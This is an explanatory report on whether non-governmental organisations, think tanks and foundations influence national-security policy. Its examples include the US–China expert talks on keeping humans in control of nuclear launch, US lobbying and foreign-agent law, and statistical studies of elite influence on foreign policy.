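# Can Non-Governmental Organisations Influence National-Security Decisions? The Evidence from Nuclear Arms Control and Military AI

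## Who the outsiders are and what counts as influence

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are non-profit bodies outside government. In national security they include campaign groups, associations of scientists and doctors, think tanks (which produce policy research and try to get officials and legislators to use it) and private foundations, which mainly give grants. Since the early years of the nuclear age, such groups have tried to change how many nuclear weapons states hold, where they put them and when they would use them. More recently, some have also tried to influence how militaries use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have sometimes done what these groups wanted, but it is much harder to establish whether they did it because of the groups.

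In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of private meetings between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The experts found that they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced the same principle, which China had never stated before (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Two months later Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, told a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describes more than a year of official negotiation. He calls unofficial talks valuable but does not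 credit them with any part in producing the statement. The experts may have caused the statement, helped it along, or simply held a sensible view that the two governments reached by themselves.

### The kinds of outsider

The groups differ in what they can offer a government or threaten it with. Professional associations rely on their expertise. In *Civil society and nuclear disarmament* (2010), a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the historian Lawrence Wittner put the membership of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War at about 57,000. The group bases its case against nuclear weapons on their medical effects, and it worked with associations of lawyers and engineers on a model treaty to abolish them.

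Mass-membership groups depend on their numbers and on politicians who worry about voters. Wittner put the membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament at 35,000 and that of the American group Peace Action at 100,000. Other groups are coalitions, such as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which the physicians' group launched and more than 200 organisations backed by 2010. Global Zero, which high-ranking political and military figures set up in 2008, instead sought elite support and kept its distance from the peace movement.

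Think tanks work closer to officials and often employ former ones. Kahl was the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy under Biden before he led the Brookings team. An "outsider" is therefore someone who currently works outside government but may still have contacts inside it. Foundations are further from officials. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the US–Chinese meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Such funders act mostly through other people's work, so any influence their money has on a government's decision must pass through an extra step.

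### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. The definitions here follow those of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that runs such talks itself. Track one talks are between governments, as in arms-control negotiations or most United Nations meetings, and only these talks can bind a state. The United States and China last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start another.

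Track 1.5 dialogues bring officials together with private experts. From 2004 to 2019, two American policy institutes, one after the other, ran a US–Chinese dialogue on nuclear weapons for serving and retired officials and military officers, along with think-tank staff.

Track two brings together private experts only. Joseph Montville defined it as unofficial interaction that helps leaders by exploring solutions without bargaining for advantage, and a Princeton University research group adopted his definition. Montville added a second purpose, educating public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace. The organisers of the US–Chinese meetings argue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore a new issue before governments have fully developed their positions. Outside ideas probably have the best chance of influencing policy at that stage, but their influence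 is also hardest to detect then, because there is no settled official position against which to measure a change.

### Who decides, and why they are hard to reach

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that senior officers advise the president and transmit the order, but that neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes after warning of a missile attack to absorb the information and decide.

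In some other nuclear-armed states, it is unclear who can order a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the French president has sole authority and that Russia's system is meant to stop any one person from issuing the command. For China, it relies on a 2004 military text, which suggests that the power lies with the Central Military Commission or perhaps with its chairman alone. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) adds that a leader may have the legal authority to order a launch but not the physical ability to carry it out unless several subordinates act together.

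No NGO will be consulted during those ten minutes. If outsiders affect the use of nuclear weapons, they do so years earlier, by influencing the plans, equipment and rules that determine the leader's options. More people take part in those decisions. Defence ministries and armed forces write the plans and specify the weapons, foreign ministries negotiate, and legislatures approve funding and, in many countries, treaties. Wittner considers the US Senate's refusal in 1999 to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests one of the disarmament movement's worst defeats.

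Allies also influence American nuclear policy. The Obama and Biden administrations both considered declaring that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter strategic attack. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that such a policy conflicts with the wishes of allies without nuclear weapons, who want the United States to stay committed to using its arsenal against anyone who does them extreme damage. A campaign that persuades Washington may still fail because of opposition from an allied government it has never met with.

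Secrecy is the more obvious barrier. In March 2024 Biden approved new guidance on how the United States would use its nuclear forces. The White House never announced it, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that the document existed only as a few paper copies. Outsiders cannot comment on a draft they do not know exists, and they cannot easily find out afterwards whether their earlier arguments influenced it.

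There are also fewer interest groups working on foreign policy than on domestic matters. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart found that 1,101 of the 25,189 American interest groups in a 2008 directory, about 4 per cent, dealt with foreign policy. Only seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors over twenty years were foreign-policy groups. She attributes this partly to American voters, who care more about domestic matters, so a legislator gains little from becoming expert in foreign ones. She also attributes it to classification, since companies can lobby openly for a fighter aircraft but can say almost nothing in public about a spy satellite.

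Zegart's subject was intelligence, which is more secretive than most of defence. Nuclear policy seems to fall somewhere in between. The cost of a new missile appears in a public budget, but its targets are secret. Outsiders will therefore probably have more influence on spending and treaties than on war plans. But they can also benefit when few people make a decision. If only five people decide, an outsider who persuades one of them has achieved a great deal, and an organisation with good contacts may need no public support.

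### Five levels of influence

Much of the theory comes from research on environmental treaties, where NGOs are numerous and negotiations fairly open. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that influence occurs when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. They objected to the habit of treating access, activity or resources as influence, because a group can attend every session and publish many papers without changing anything.

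Their definition fits a negotiation, but national-security decisions are made in more places and over more years, so it helps to separate five things an outsider might achieve.

The weakest thing that might count as influence is getting a hearing. The editor of the UNIDIR collection wrote that in the talks on banning landmines and cluster munitions, states treated civil society as a partner in the process instead of leaving it outside the chamber to cheer. By Betsill and Corell's standard, a seat is only an opportunity for influence, since the negotiators may listen politely and carry on as before.

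The next kind of influence is changing the agenda, meaning what officials spend their time on. Governments usually talked about deterrence and balance, but ICAN and its allies wanted them to discuss what nuclear explosions do to people. In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, referred to the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear use in their conference's final document. *The Role of Civil Society in Reducing Nuclear Dangers* (Moorjani, 2022) recounts how a group of states without nuclear weapons then pushed for three international conferences on the evidence about these consequences.

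Outsiders may also change official wording. At the treaty's 2022 review conference, governments excluded NGOs from negotiating the final document, but Moorjani finds the NGOs' language in the draft, such as on working with communities that nuclear weapons have harmed. The conference ended without adopting the draft. Even adopted wording can have little effect, although diplomats sometimes hold one another to a sentence many years later.

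Changing a decision is a stronger form of influence. New Zealanders had protested against nuclear tests in the Pacific since the 1950s, and by 1984 candidates were campaigning on anti-nuclear policies. The Labour government that took office that year passed a law in 1987 making the country a nuclear-free zone. This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing a decision, but New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up, and the protesters could vote for the politicians who made the decision.

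The hardest thing to change is what armed forces do, such as where ships sail, what is on alert and which targets are in the plan. New Zealand again provides a modest example. In 1985 its government refused to let an American warship dock, and the ship stayed away. The United States responded by suspending its security obligations to New Zealand, and it did not change its arsenal.

There is some statistical evidence that success at one level does not carry over to the next. *When Does Government Listen to the Public?* analysed the attention that American presidents and legislators gave to every field of federal policy between 1971 and 2001. In fields with more voluntary associations, the president's annual State of the Union address reflected the public's priorities more strongly. The study found no such positive effect at later stages of policymaking, where institutions resist change more.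 An organisation that claims to have put its issue on the president's agenda and a sceptic who says nothing came of it could therefore both be right.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Researchers use the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of showing that an outsider's work, and not something else, changed policy. In national security, at least four things make this hard to show.

Officials tend to choose advisers who already agree with them. When a minister consults a think tank and then adopts its proposal, the think tank may have persuaded the minister, or the minister may have wanted support for an existing view. Influence is even harder to identify when the advisers are former officials. Kahl had run Pentagon policy for Biden, so a match between his team's views and those of Biden's White House would be unsurprising whether his team had influenced the White House or the reverse.

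Groups also claim credit, since they have donors to satisfy. At the Brookings webinar Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, said of the progress on human control that "it came from the publication of a common glossary", a list of AI terms that the two teams had published a few months before the presidents met. He offered no evidence for this strong causal claim. Officials also have an interest in how the story is told. A national security adviser who spent a year on a negotiation may be reluctant to say that professors had already done the work.

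Governments hide their reasons, which can make outsiders look weaker or stronger than they are. Zegart notes that the mere possibility of a congressional hearing may stop an agency from doing something, and that from outside this looks like no oversight. Fear of a public campaign could work the same way. If an official drops a plan because it would cause protests, historians will find no protest and perhaps no document either.

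A common cause, such as a crisis or a technical shock, can change the views of campaigners, experts and governments at the same time, without any of them persuading the others. Dumbacher writes that accidents with nuclear weapons in Spain and Greenland led Congress to restrict training, and that the US Air Force is no longer allowed to fly training missions with real nuclear weapons. Any group that had been asking for such a rule could have counted it as a victory. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the US–Chinese meetings, said at the webinar that they began partly because of worry about an arms race after breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Officials in Washington and Beijing had seen the same breakthroughs as the organisers of the meetings.

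### Four tests

Betsill and Corell addressed such difficulties by combining two methods. They used process tracing to follow the evidence step by step from the NGO's action to the outcome, and counterfactual analysis to consider what would have happened if the NGO had done nothing. Four working questions follow from these methods, and the US–Chinese statement shows how much can be learned from each.

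*Did the outside idea come first?* An organisation cannot have originated a policy that the government already held. But this test is easy to pass, because think tanks publish so much that somebody will have proposed almost any policy beforehand. It is also easy to misapply. The expert meetings began five years before the presidents' statement, but that does not establish when the principle first came up in them. Sullivan mentions that Russia had already opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so governments were arguing over the idea among themselves before Biden and Xi agreed on it.

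The best evidence of a route from outsiders to a decision is a particular memo, briefing or person that carried the idea from the meeting room to someone with the power to act, followed by a change in what that someone said or did. A shared acquaintance is weak evidence, because nearly everybody in the field in Washington has one.

*Do insiders confirm it?* Testimony is most valuable when it goes against the witness's interests, as when an official gives away credit he could have kept. Dumbacher says she worked on the specifics of the human-control commitment while in government, and she does not mention the expert meetings. But her article was short and about the president's launch authority, so the omission proves very little. Private papers from the time are better evidence than recollections, but states may keep them closed for decades.

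*Does a rival explanation do as well?* This is the most demanding of the four questions, and the one advocates are least likely to try to answer. For the presidents' statement, the rival explanation is ordinary diplomacy. American officials wanted the sentence, pressed for it for a year and got it. Anyone crediting the experts would have to find something this account doesn't explain, such as why China accepted language that its Russian partner had opposed, and show that the meetings explain it better. The answer may also differ between levels of influence. Experts could have eased the drafting by giving officials on both sides a common vocabulary, even if the two presidents would have reached the same decision without them.

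## Where advising ends and lobbying begins

American tax law would probably not class the conversations Kahl's team had with officials as lobbying, whatever the team contributed to the presidents' statement. In ordinary speech, lobbying means urging a government to adopt a policy, as distinct from advising it on the options. For charities, Congress instead limited attempts to influence legislation but left them largely free to press the executive branch, which makes most of the decisions about nuclear weapons.

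### How much a charity may lobby

Most American think tanks and many campaign groups are public charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, attempts to influence legislation can be "no substantial part" of their activities.

Neither Congress nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has set a numerical threshold for "substantial" lobbying. Under its guidance, the IRS considers all the facts of a case, including the money a charity spends on lobbying and the time its staff and volunteers give to it. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. If it does, it also owes 5 per cent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe another 5 per cent.

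Since 1976, charities other than churches and private foundations have been able to choose the spending test of section 501(h) instead. A charity does this by filing a short form, and a sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* then determines how much it can spend on lobbying. A think tank that spends $3 million a year, all of it on its charitable purposes, would calculate its limit as follows.

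| Part of the budget | Rate | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Whole $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

This think tank can spend a tenth of its budget, or $300,000, on lobbying without penalty. If it spends $340,000, it owes a quarter of the $40,000 excess, or $10,000. Only a quarter of the allowance, or $75,000, can go on "grass-roots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. The think tank would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending averaged more than $450,000 a year over four years, which is 150 per cent of the limit. Lobbying by unpaid volunteers doesn't count towards the limit, because the test covers only spending.

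The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide for charities, gives the same cap. A think tank with a budget of $100 million can therefore spend only 1 per cent of it on lobbying. Congress has never raised the cap for inflation. Groups that want to lobby more often set up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4), which has no such cap but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. The Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress, while its sister charity, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, does research and education.

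### The Pentagon and the Senate

Whether any of this matters to a group depends on what counts as lobbying. The Treasury defines it in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, published in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. A direct lobbying communication must refer to specific legislation, express a view on it, and go to a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who may help to formulate the legislation. If it goes to an executive official, its main purpose must also be to influence the legislation. Executive departments are not legislative bodies, so their own policies and rules are not legislation.

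Suppose a think tank wants the Pentagon to stop planning to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Its director can meet the policy staff every week, give them a draft of a new doctrine and urge them to adopt it. None of this is lobbying for tax purposes, because a doctrine is not legislation. Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities* likewise says that an organisation can discuss clean-air rules with a senior environmental official without lobbying. The director can probably also ask a member of Congress to write to the Pentagon about the doctrine, since one of the Treasury's examples treats a similar letter about an agency's regulations as not lobbying. But she is lobbying if she asks a senator even once to vote for an amendment that cuts off money for the plan.

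Budgets are a harder case. Officials who prepare the Pentagon's annual request help formulate a spending bill, so urging them to leave out a missile could be lobbying if the main purpose is to change the bill. But if an organisation said it was discussing strategy, that would be difficult to disprove.

Treaties require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Under the regulation, a treaty that the president must submit to the Senate counts as legislation as soon as the president's representative begins negotiating with the other prospective parties. An organisation could therefore be advising when it sends a State Department official a memo on warhead limits in January, but lobbying when it sends the same official the same memo in June, if talks opened in between. Asking a senator to vote for the finished treaty is plainly lobbying.

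This rule does not cover political commitments that never go to the Senate, such as the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions. Outsiders could spend as much as they liked pressing the White House for that statement, and none of it would count against their lobbying allowance. The Senate last approved a treaty reducing nuclear weapons in 2010, and much of what NGOs now ask for in arms control therefore falls outside the rule.

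### Research and invited advice

Even a communication that backs a bill may not count as lobbying if it qualifies as "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study can support a position provided that it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In one of the Treasury's examples, an organisation studies a pesticide, concludes that the Senate should pass a pending ban and names the undecided senators on the committee. That study qualifies, but it would not if it included a call for readers to write to those senators. A "fact sheet" that omits experiments with contrary results does not qualify either.

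How an organisation later uses its research can also affect whether the research counts as lobbying. The eCFR gives the example of a group that spends $5,000 on a balanced report for a campaign about illegal drugs, then mails it to 10,000 people with a request to contact legislators. The group has to count the cost of both the research and the mailing as grass-roots lobbying. If it had first sent the same report to universities and newspapers on the usual scale for such work, only the cost of the mailing would count.

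The other important exception covers invited advice. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the rules for private foundations, and its test for invited advice also applies to public charities. A committee or other government body must ask in writing and in its own name, and the answer must be available to all its members. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to a think tank asking whether inspectors could verify a treaty and whether the Senate should approve it, the think tank could answer both questions. A letter from a single senator, or a phone call from that senator's staff, would not be enough. Executive officials can also invite advice. In one example, a State Department official writes to ask a foundation what position the United States should take in treaty negotiations, and the foundation's reply counts as technical advice.

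### Tighter limits on foundations

Private foundations have no lobbying allowance. According to the Civic Research Institute, a foundation that spends money on lobbying owes 20 per cent of the amount in tax, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 5 per cent. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* does keep the exceptions for nonpartisan research and for advice requested in writing.

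Foundations can still support charities that lobby. A grant for general support is not a taxable expenditure as long as the foundation does not earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends it that way. For a particular project, the foundation can give as much as the non-lobbying part of the budget. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A $150,000 grant would not be a taxable expenditure, but if the foundation paid the full $200,000, $20,000 of it would be. These rules make influence harder to trace through grant records, because a foundation can accurately report that it paid for no lobbying while its money keeps a lobbying organisation open.

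### Lobbying registers and advisory boards

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people to register and report lobbying but does not cap it. It defines lobbying much more broadly than tax law does. A conversation with White House staff, a senior Pentagon appointee or a general about almost any federal policy can be a "lobbying contact", so the director who argues for a new launch doctrine may well be lobbying under this law.

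She may still never have to register. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one such contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time on lobbying over three months. The organisation's lobbying expenses must also exceed a threshold, set at $16,000 a quarter since 2025. A charity that has chosen the 501(h) test can use the tax definition of lobbying for its dealings with the executive branch, which excludes most discussion of doctrine. A think tank could therefore press the Pentagon for years without appearing in the public register, and a researcher who measured influence by counting registered lobbyists would miss it.

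The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when officials set up or use a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice. Such a committee needs a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints and public notice of its meetings, which are normally open unless they deal with classified or other protected matters. An official who consults experts one by one does not need a charter, and neither does a think tank that convenes its own experts and sends the findings to the government. Track-two teams generally fall into this last category. If the Pentagon started running such a team as its own source of recommendations, the act could apply.

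A seat on an official board gives outsiders a recognised way to advise the government, but they can lose it. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the terms of all members of the Pentagon's advisory committees, including the Defense Policy Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The requirement that the committees be balanced did not prevent this, because the department chooses the members and can replace them.

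### Foreign agents and private diplomacy

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 is a more serious worry for people in track-two talks. It requires anyone who acts in the United States as the agent of a "foreign principal" to register and disclose the relationship, unless an exemption applies. The definitions in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* are very broad. The principal can be a foreign charity or a private individual abroad, and an agent can be someone who merely acts at the principal's "request". Covered activities include trying to influence officials or the public on American foreign policy.

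An American expert who returns from a meeting in Beijing and briefs the National Security Council on what she heard and what she recommends has a good case that she is acting for herself. If she presses a particular proposal on the White House because a Chinese participant asked her to, she begins to look like an agent. ICNL (2026), a group that works on the law of non-profits, notes that some courts have required a request to specific people rather than a general plea, but the statute does not define "request". Academic work is exempt, but under the department's regulations, people who engage in political activities cannot use the exemption.

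Taking foreign money does not by itself require a group to register. In March 2024 the Justice Department advised an American non-profit that it need not register over a grant from a foreign non-profit, because the work served the American group's own aims and no foreign government directed it. By that reasoning, an American institute could take money from Australia's Minderoo Foundation for talks with China without registering, as long as it kept control of the project. However, the opinion does not bind the department in other cases. FARA.us' *FARA One Pager for Nonprofits* (2026) adds that exemptions are generally easier to get when the foreign partner is not a government or political party, so groups whose Chinese partners are state institutions may find them harder to get.

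FARA enforcement policy has changed more than once since the start of 2025. In February of that year Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Seven months later President Trump told terrorism task forces to investigate NGOs with close foreign ties for possible violations. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department was considering a final rule with wider exemptions for corporations and law firms, though it gave no date. The following month the department issued a public warning about unregistered agents, which Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes as a possible sign of more enforcement.

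Lawyers disagree somewhat about where this is heading. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* argues that the Justice Department is trying to narrow the main exemptions. Yet in June 2025 the department exempted an American non-profit even though a foreign entity could appoint its director. Prosecutions of non-profits have been rare, and ICNL lists more ordinary burdens, such as legal fees, delay and staff who do not want their names on a foreign-agent filing. Those burdens are probably enough to make a small organisation turn down a meeting.

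Congress may also require tax-exempt organisations to report foreign donations to the IRS. A House committee passed a bill to do so in July 2026 (Mizell, 2026, *House committee passes Foreign Funding Transparency Act to expose foreign donations*). In September, Democrats on the Committee on House Administration accused the administration of turning the IRS against non-profits it dislikes, in *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), a partisan document from an election year. The written limits on charities' lobbying have not changed, but a group that fears an investigation may lobby much less than they allow.

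The Logan Act of 1799 sounds more alarming than FARA, but it has led to only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. Under the Act, an American citizen commits a crime by communicating with a foreign government, without the US government's authority, to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Read literally, this might cover a professor who urges a Chinese official to accept limits on AI in nuclear command. Participants therefore still have good reason to keep the State Department informed and to make clear that they do not speak for the US government.

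### Britain, Russia and China

British judges draw the line closer to everyday usage, treating an attempt to change government policy as political whether or not it involves legislation. An organisation whose purpose is political cannot be a charity, but a charity can campaign for a policy change to support its charitable aims, as long as campaigning does not become its only activity. Pressing the Ministry of Defence to change nuclear doctrine is therefore political activity in Britain, while the American equivalent does not count as lobbying for tax purposes. Britain has no sliding scale for how much campaigning a charity may do, so trustees must judge the limit themselves.

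Two cases from this report's field show the distinction. In 2000 the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to the Project on Demilitarisation because the project set out to persuade people that disarmament was the way to peace. The same court had earlier upheld a gift supporting Wilton Park, a conference centre where officials and private experts discuss international affairs, because it considered those discussions educational.

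In Russia and China, it is often unclear whether the people taking part in talks are independent of the government. The Russian International Affairs Council, which regularly hosts foreign experts, was created by presidential order, and the Foreign Ministry was one of its founders. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has ties to the Ministry of State Security, and Tsinghua, Brookings' partner, is a state university. Independent groups have much less freedom to operate. Russia closed the Carnegie Moscow Center in 2022, and since 2017 China has required foreign NGOs to find an official sponsor and register with the police.

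Dependence on the state has some advantages for diplomacy. A Chinese scholar who works for a ministry's institute may get a memo to the minister much faster than an American professor would. But this dependence also makes influence harder to identify. When such a scholar accepts an American idea, he may have changed his mind, or he may be reporting a position his government already holds.

### Access and neutrality

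Officials decide whether to trust a visitor based on what she knows, whom she has worked for and what she is likely to do with what they tell her, rather than on her organisation's tax status.

Advisers need a security clearance to comment on the actual plan, but the clearance bars them from telling the public what is wrong with it. Campaigners without one can speak freely but have to guess at the plan. Former officials have an advantage, but the law delays it. For a year after leaving, a senior official generally may not contact her old department on someone else's behalf to seek official action. This applies to doctrine as well as bills, so a recent under-secretary could break the ethics law with a conversation that would not count as lobbying under tax law. Former officials who hope to return to government may also be careful not to embarrass a future employer.

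Funding creates similar pressures. An institute that depends on Pentagon contracts can lose them, and a group that depends on foundation grants has to keep the foundations' programme officers interested. Researchers have surveyed think-tank staff about how much funders affect their work.

Advisers who avoid taking sides say their neutrality gives them access. An official can share a half-formed idea with them without worrying that it will end up in a press release, and a rival government can send experts to a meeting without fearing that the hosts will use it for a publicity campaign. Neutrality also makes advice more informative. If a group has opposed every new missile for forty years, the Pentagon learns very little about the next one from the group's opposition. The same conclusion from an institute that approved of the last two missiles might make an official reconsider.

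Critics reply that much of this neutrality is advocacy under another name. Somebody chose to hold talks on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches and decided which experts to invite. Under the tax rules, a study can endorse a bill, name the undecided senators and still count as "nonpartisan", which strengthens the critics' case. Other critics have almost the opposite worry, that access makes advisers too cautious. An adviser who wants to be invited back may propose a safer way to run the arsenal and never ask whether the country should have one. This is hard to test, because an adviser who never mentions abolition may think it is a bad idea.

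Neutrality does not guarantee access either. In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, which presents itself as nonpartisan, and then suspended its staff's participation in think-tank events generally. The officials in charge did not regard these organisations as neutral, and the organisations could not settle the question by insisting they were. A reputation for fairness still seems useful, as the advisers say, but only with officials who value it. An institute shows its independence better by publishing findings that its funders or government contacts do not want than by calling itself nonpartisan.

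## What statistics, surveys and experiments show

A single agreement between two governments, such as the Biden–Xi statement, can have several explanations. Political scientists have tried to get round this problem by studying hundreds of policy questions at once. An outside group and the government may agree on any one question by chance, but chance is a poor explanation if officials repeatedly side with the same group, even when other groups disagree. The officials may still have influenced the group.

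### Whose views officials share

The best-known study of this kind, *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005), used surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, ran every four years from 1974 to 2002. Each time, the council polled the general public and a separate sample of "leaders", including officials, members of Congress, business executives, union leaders and experts. Across the eight rounds, the two groups answered 567 questions in common on economic, military and diplomatic policy.

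They wanted to test several theories of influence against one another, including one about experts. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised knowledge of a subject who share beliefs about what causes what and favour similar policies. Haas argued that officials turn to these experts when a problem is complex and the officials are unsure where their country's interests lie. The experts explain causes and effects, frame the debate, and suggest policies and points for negotiation. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. He traced the concept of arms control to American strategists in universities and research institutes, who worked it out before the superpowers negotiated on it. If Haas and Adler are right, experts' opinions should help to predict officials' opinions even after accounting for the views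 of business, labour and the public.

Jacobs and Page tested this with a regression in which each observation was a survey question, with the percentages of policymakers, business leaders, experts, union leaders and the public who supported a policy. The regression finds the weights on the other groups' percentages that best predict the policymakers' percentage across all the questions. The weight on business was about 0.5. If business leaders' support was 10 points higher for one proposal than for another, and the other groups supported both equally, the regression would predict about 5 points more support among policymakers for the first proposal.

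Internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent association with policymakers' views, followed by experts. Labour's association was smaller but still significant, while the general public's was considerably weaker, except under particular conditions. The pattern was broadly the same for all three kinds of policy, with some differences between the House, the Senate and the executive branch. Similarly, in a 2008–09 survey of academics that World Politics Review (2010) reported, 39 per cent ranked the preferences of domestic elites as the main influence on American foreign policy and 36 per cent chose powerful interest groups, while only 2 per cent chose public opinion.

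Jacobs and Page also ran versions of the analysis with a time lag, comparing policymakers' views with the other groups' views in an earlier survey. This only partly answers the objection that business leaders and experts were repeating the government's line, because opinions on foreign policy change slowly and experts may have picked up their earlier views from officials at the time.

Second place is less secure evidence of think tanks' influence than it appears. Elite groups gave very similar answers to most questions, and only the questions on which business leaders and experts differ can show whose views officials follow. The regression's estimates of each group's influence may therefore depend on a small number of questions. Jacobs and Page also warn that business may influence the experts. If a company pays for a think tank's research, the results could count the company's influence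 as the experts'. Officials' preference for like-minded advisers could also inflate the experts' result.

The study measures what policymakers said they wanted, which may differ from what the government did. A related working paper by Page and Jacobs, *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, describes the officials in the Chicago surveys. Each survey included about 78 of them on average. They were not selected at random, and they were more often members of Congress or middle-level officials than people at the top of the White House or the Pentagon. Page and Jacobs say that the officials' answers usually matched the positions of the institutions they worked for. That makes the answers a reasonable guide to government policy on a tariff or an aid budget, but a less reliable one on nuclear weapons, where a few senior people decide a great deal and the middle-level officials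 in the sample may not have known what those people were considering.

Campaign groups hardly feature in the 2005 results. The Chicago surveys included leaders of "special interest groups", a category that would probably have covered disarmament campaigns, but Jacobs and Page dropped it because it was poorly defined and its effects were weak. A category that mixes very different organisations would give weak results even if some of them had a lot of influence and others had none, so the weak effects don't show that campaigners don't matter.

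### The Council on Foreign Relations and its record

Luther-Davies, Doniec and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002*, looked at what the government did rather than what officials told pollsters. They used a dataset by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that records, for each survey question about a proposed policy change, whether the government made the change within four years. The dataset has 1,779 questions, 295 of them about foreign policy.

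The dataset already contained the opinions of average and affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. Luther-Davies and colleagues added the views of the Council on Foreign Relations, a non-profit organisation of business leaders, academics and current and former officials that was founded in 1921 and publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It is separate from the Chicago body that ran the surveys. Because the Council takes no official positions, the researchers collected articles, congressional testimony and other public statements by its "senior figures", such as directors, staff experts and the leaders of study groups, and graded these statements on a four-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. When these figures disagreed, the researchers judged which way the more senior ones leaned.

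For interest groups, they kept the formula that Gilens and Page had used:

Net alignment = ln(supporters + 1) − ln(opponents + 1)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and a group that only somewhat supports or opposes a change counts as half. The logarithm makes each additional group count for less than the one before. If nobody opposes a change, going from one strong supporter to three raises the score by 0.69, and it takes four more strong supporters to raise it by the same amount again.

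Considered separately, support from the Council, from business groups and from affluent Americans each made a change more likely, while support from mass-membership groups made it less likely. When Luther-Davies and colleagues put these measures into a single regression, only support from the Council and from affluent Americans still predicted what the government did. The odds of a change were about 14 times higher if the Council strongly favoured it than if the Council strongly opposed it. For example, a proposal with a 20 per cent chance of adoption against the Council's strong opposition would have about a 78 per cent chance with its strong support, everything else being equal. The estimate is imprecise, since the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 31, but even 6 would be a large difference.

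Over the whole period, the outcome matched the Council's preference on 70.5 per cent of the issues. However, the more common of the two possible outcomes, change or no change, occurred on 56.9 per cent of the issues, so someone with no influence could have been right that often by always predicting it. When the Council and affluent Americans disagreed, the outcome matched the Council's preference about 61 per cent of the time.

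Luther-Davies and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of corporate power. In their account, companies fund and help run a network of foundations, think tanks and discussion groups. The network works out what business as a whole needs from foreign policy, turns those needs into proposals, and supplies people to carry them out in government. They describe how Council study groups worked with the State Department from 1939 on plans for the war and the peace. One group set out how large a trading area the American economy would need, and officials appear, from government archives, to have accepted the group's general outlook by 1942.

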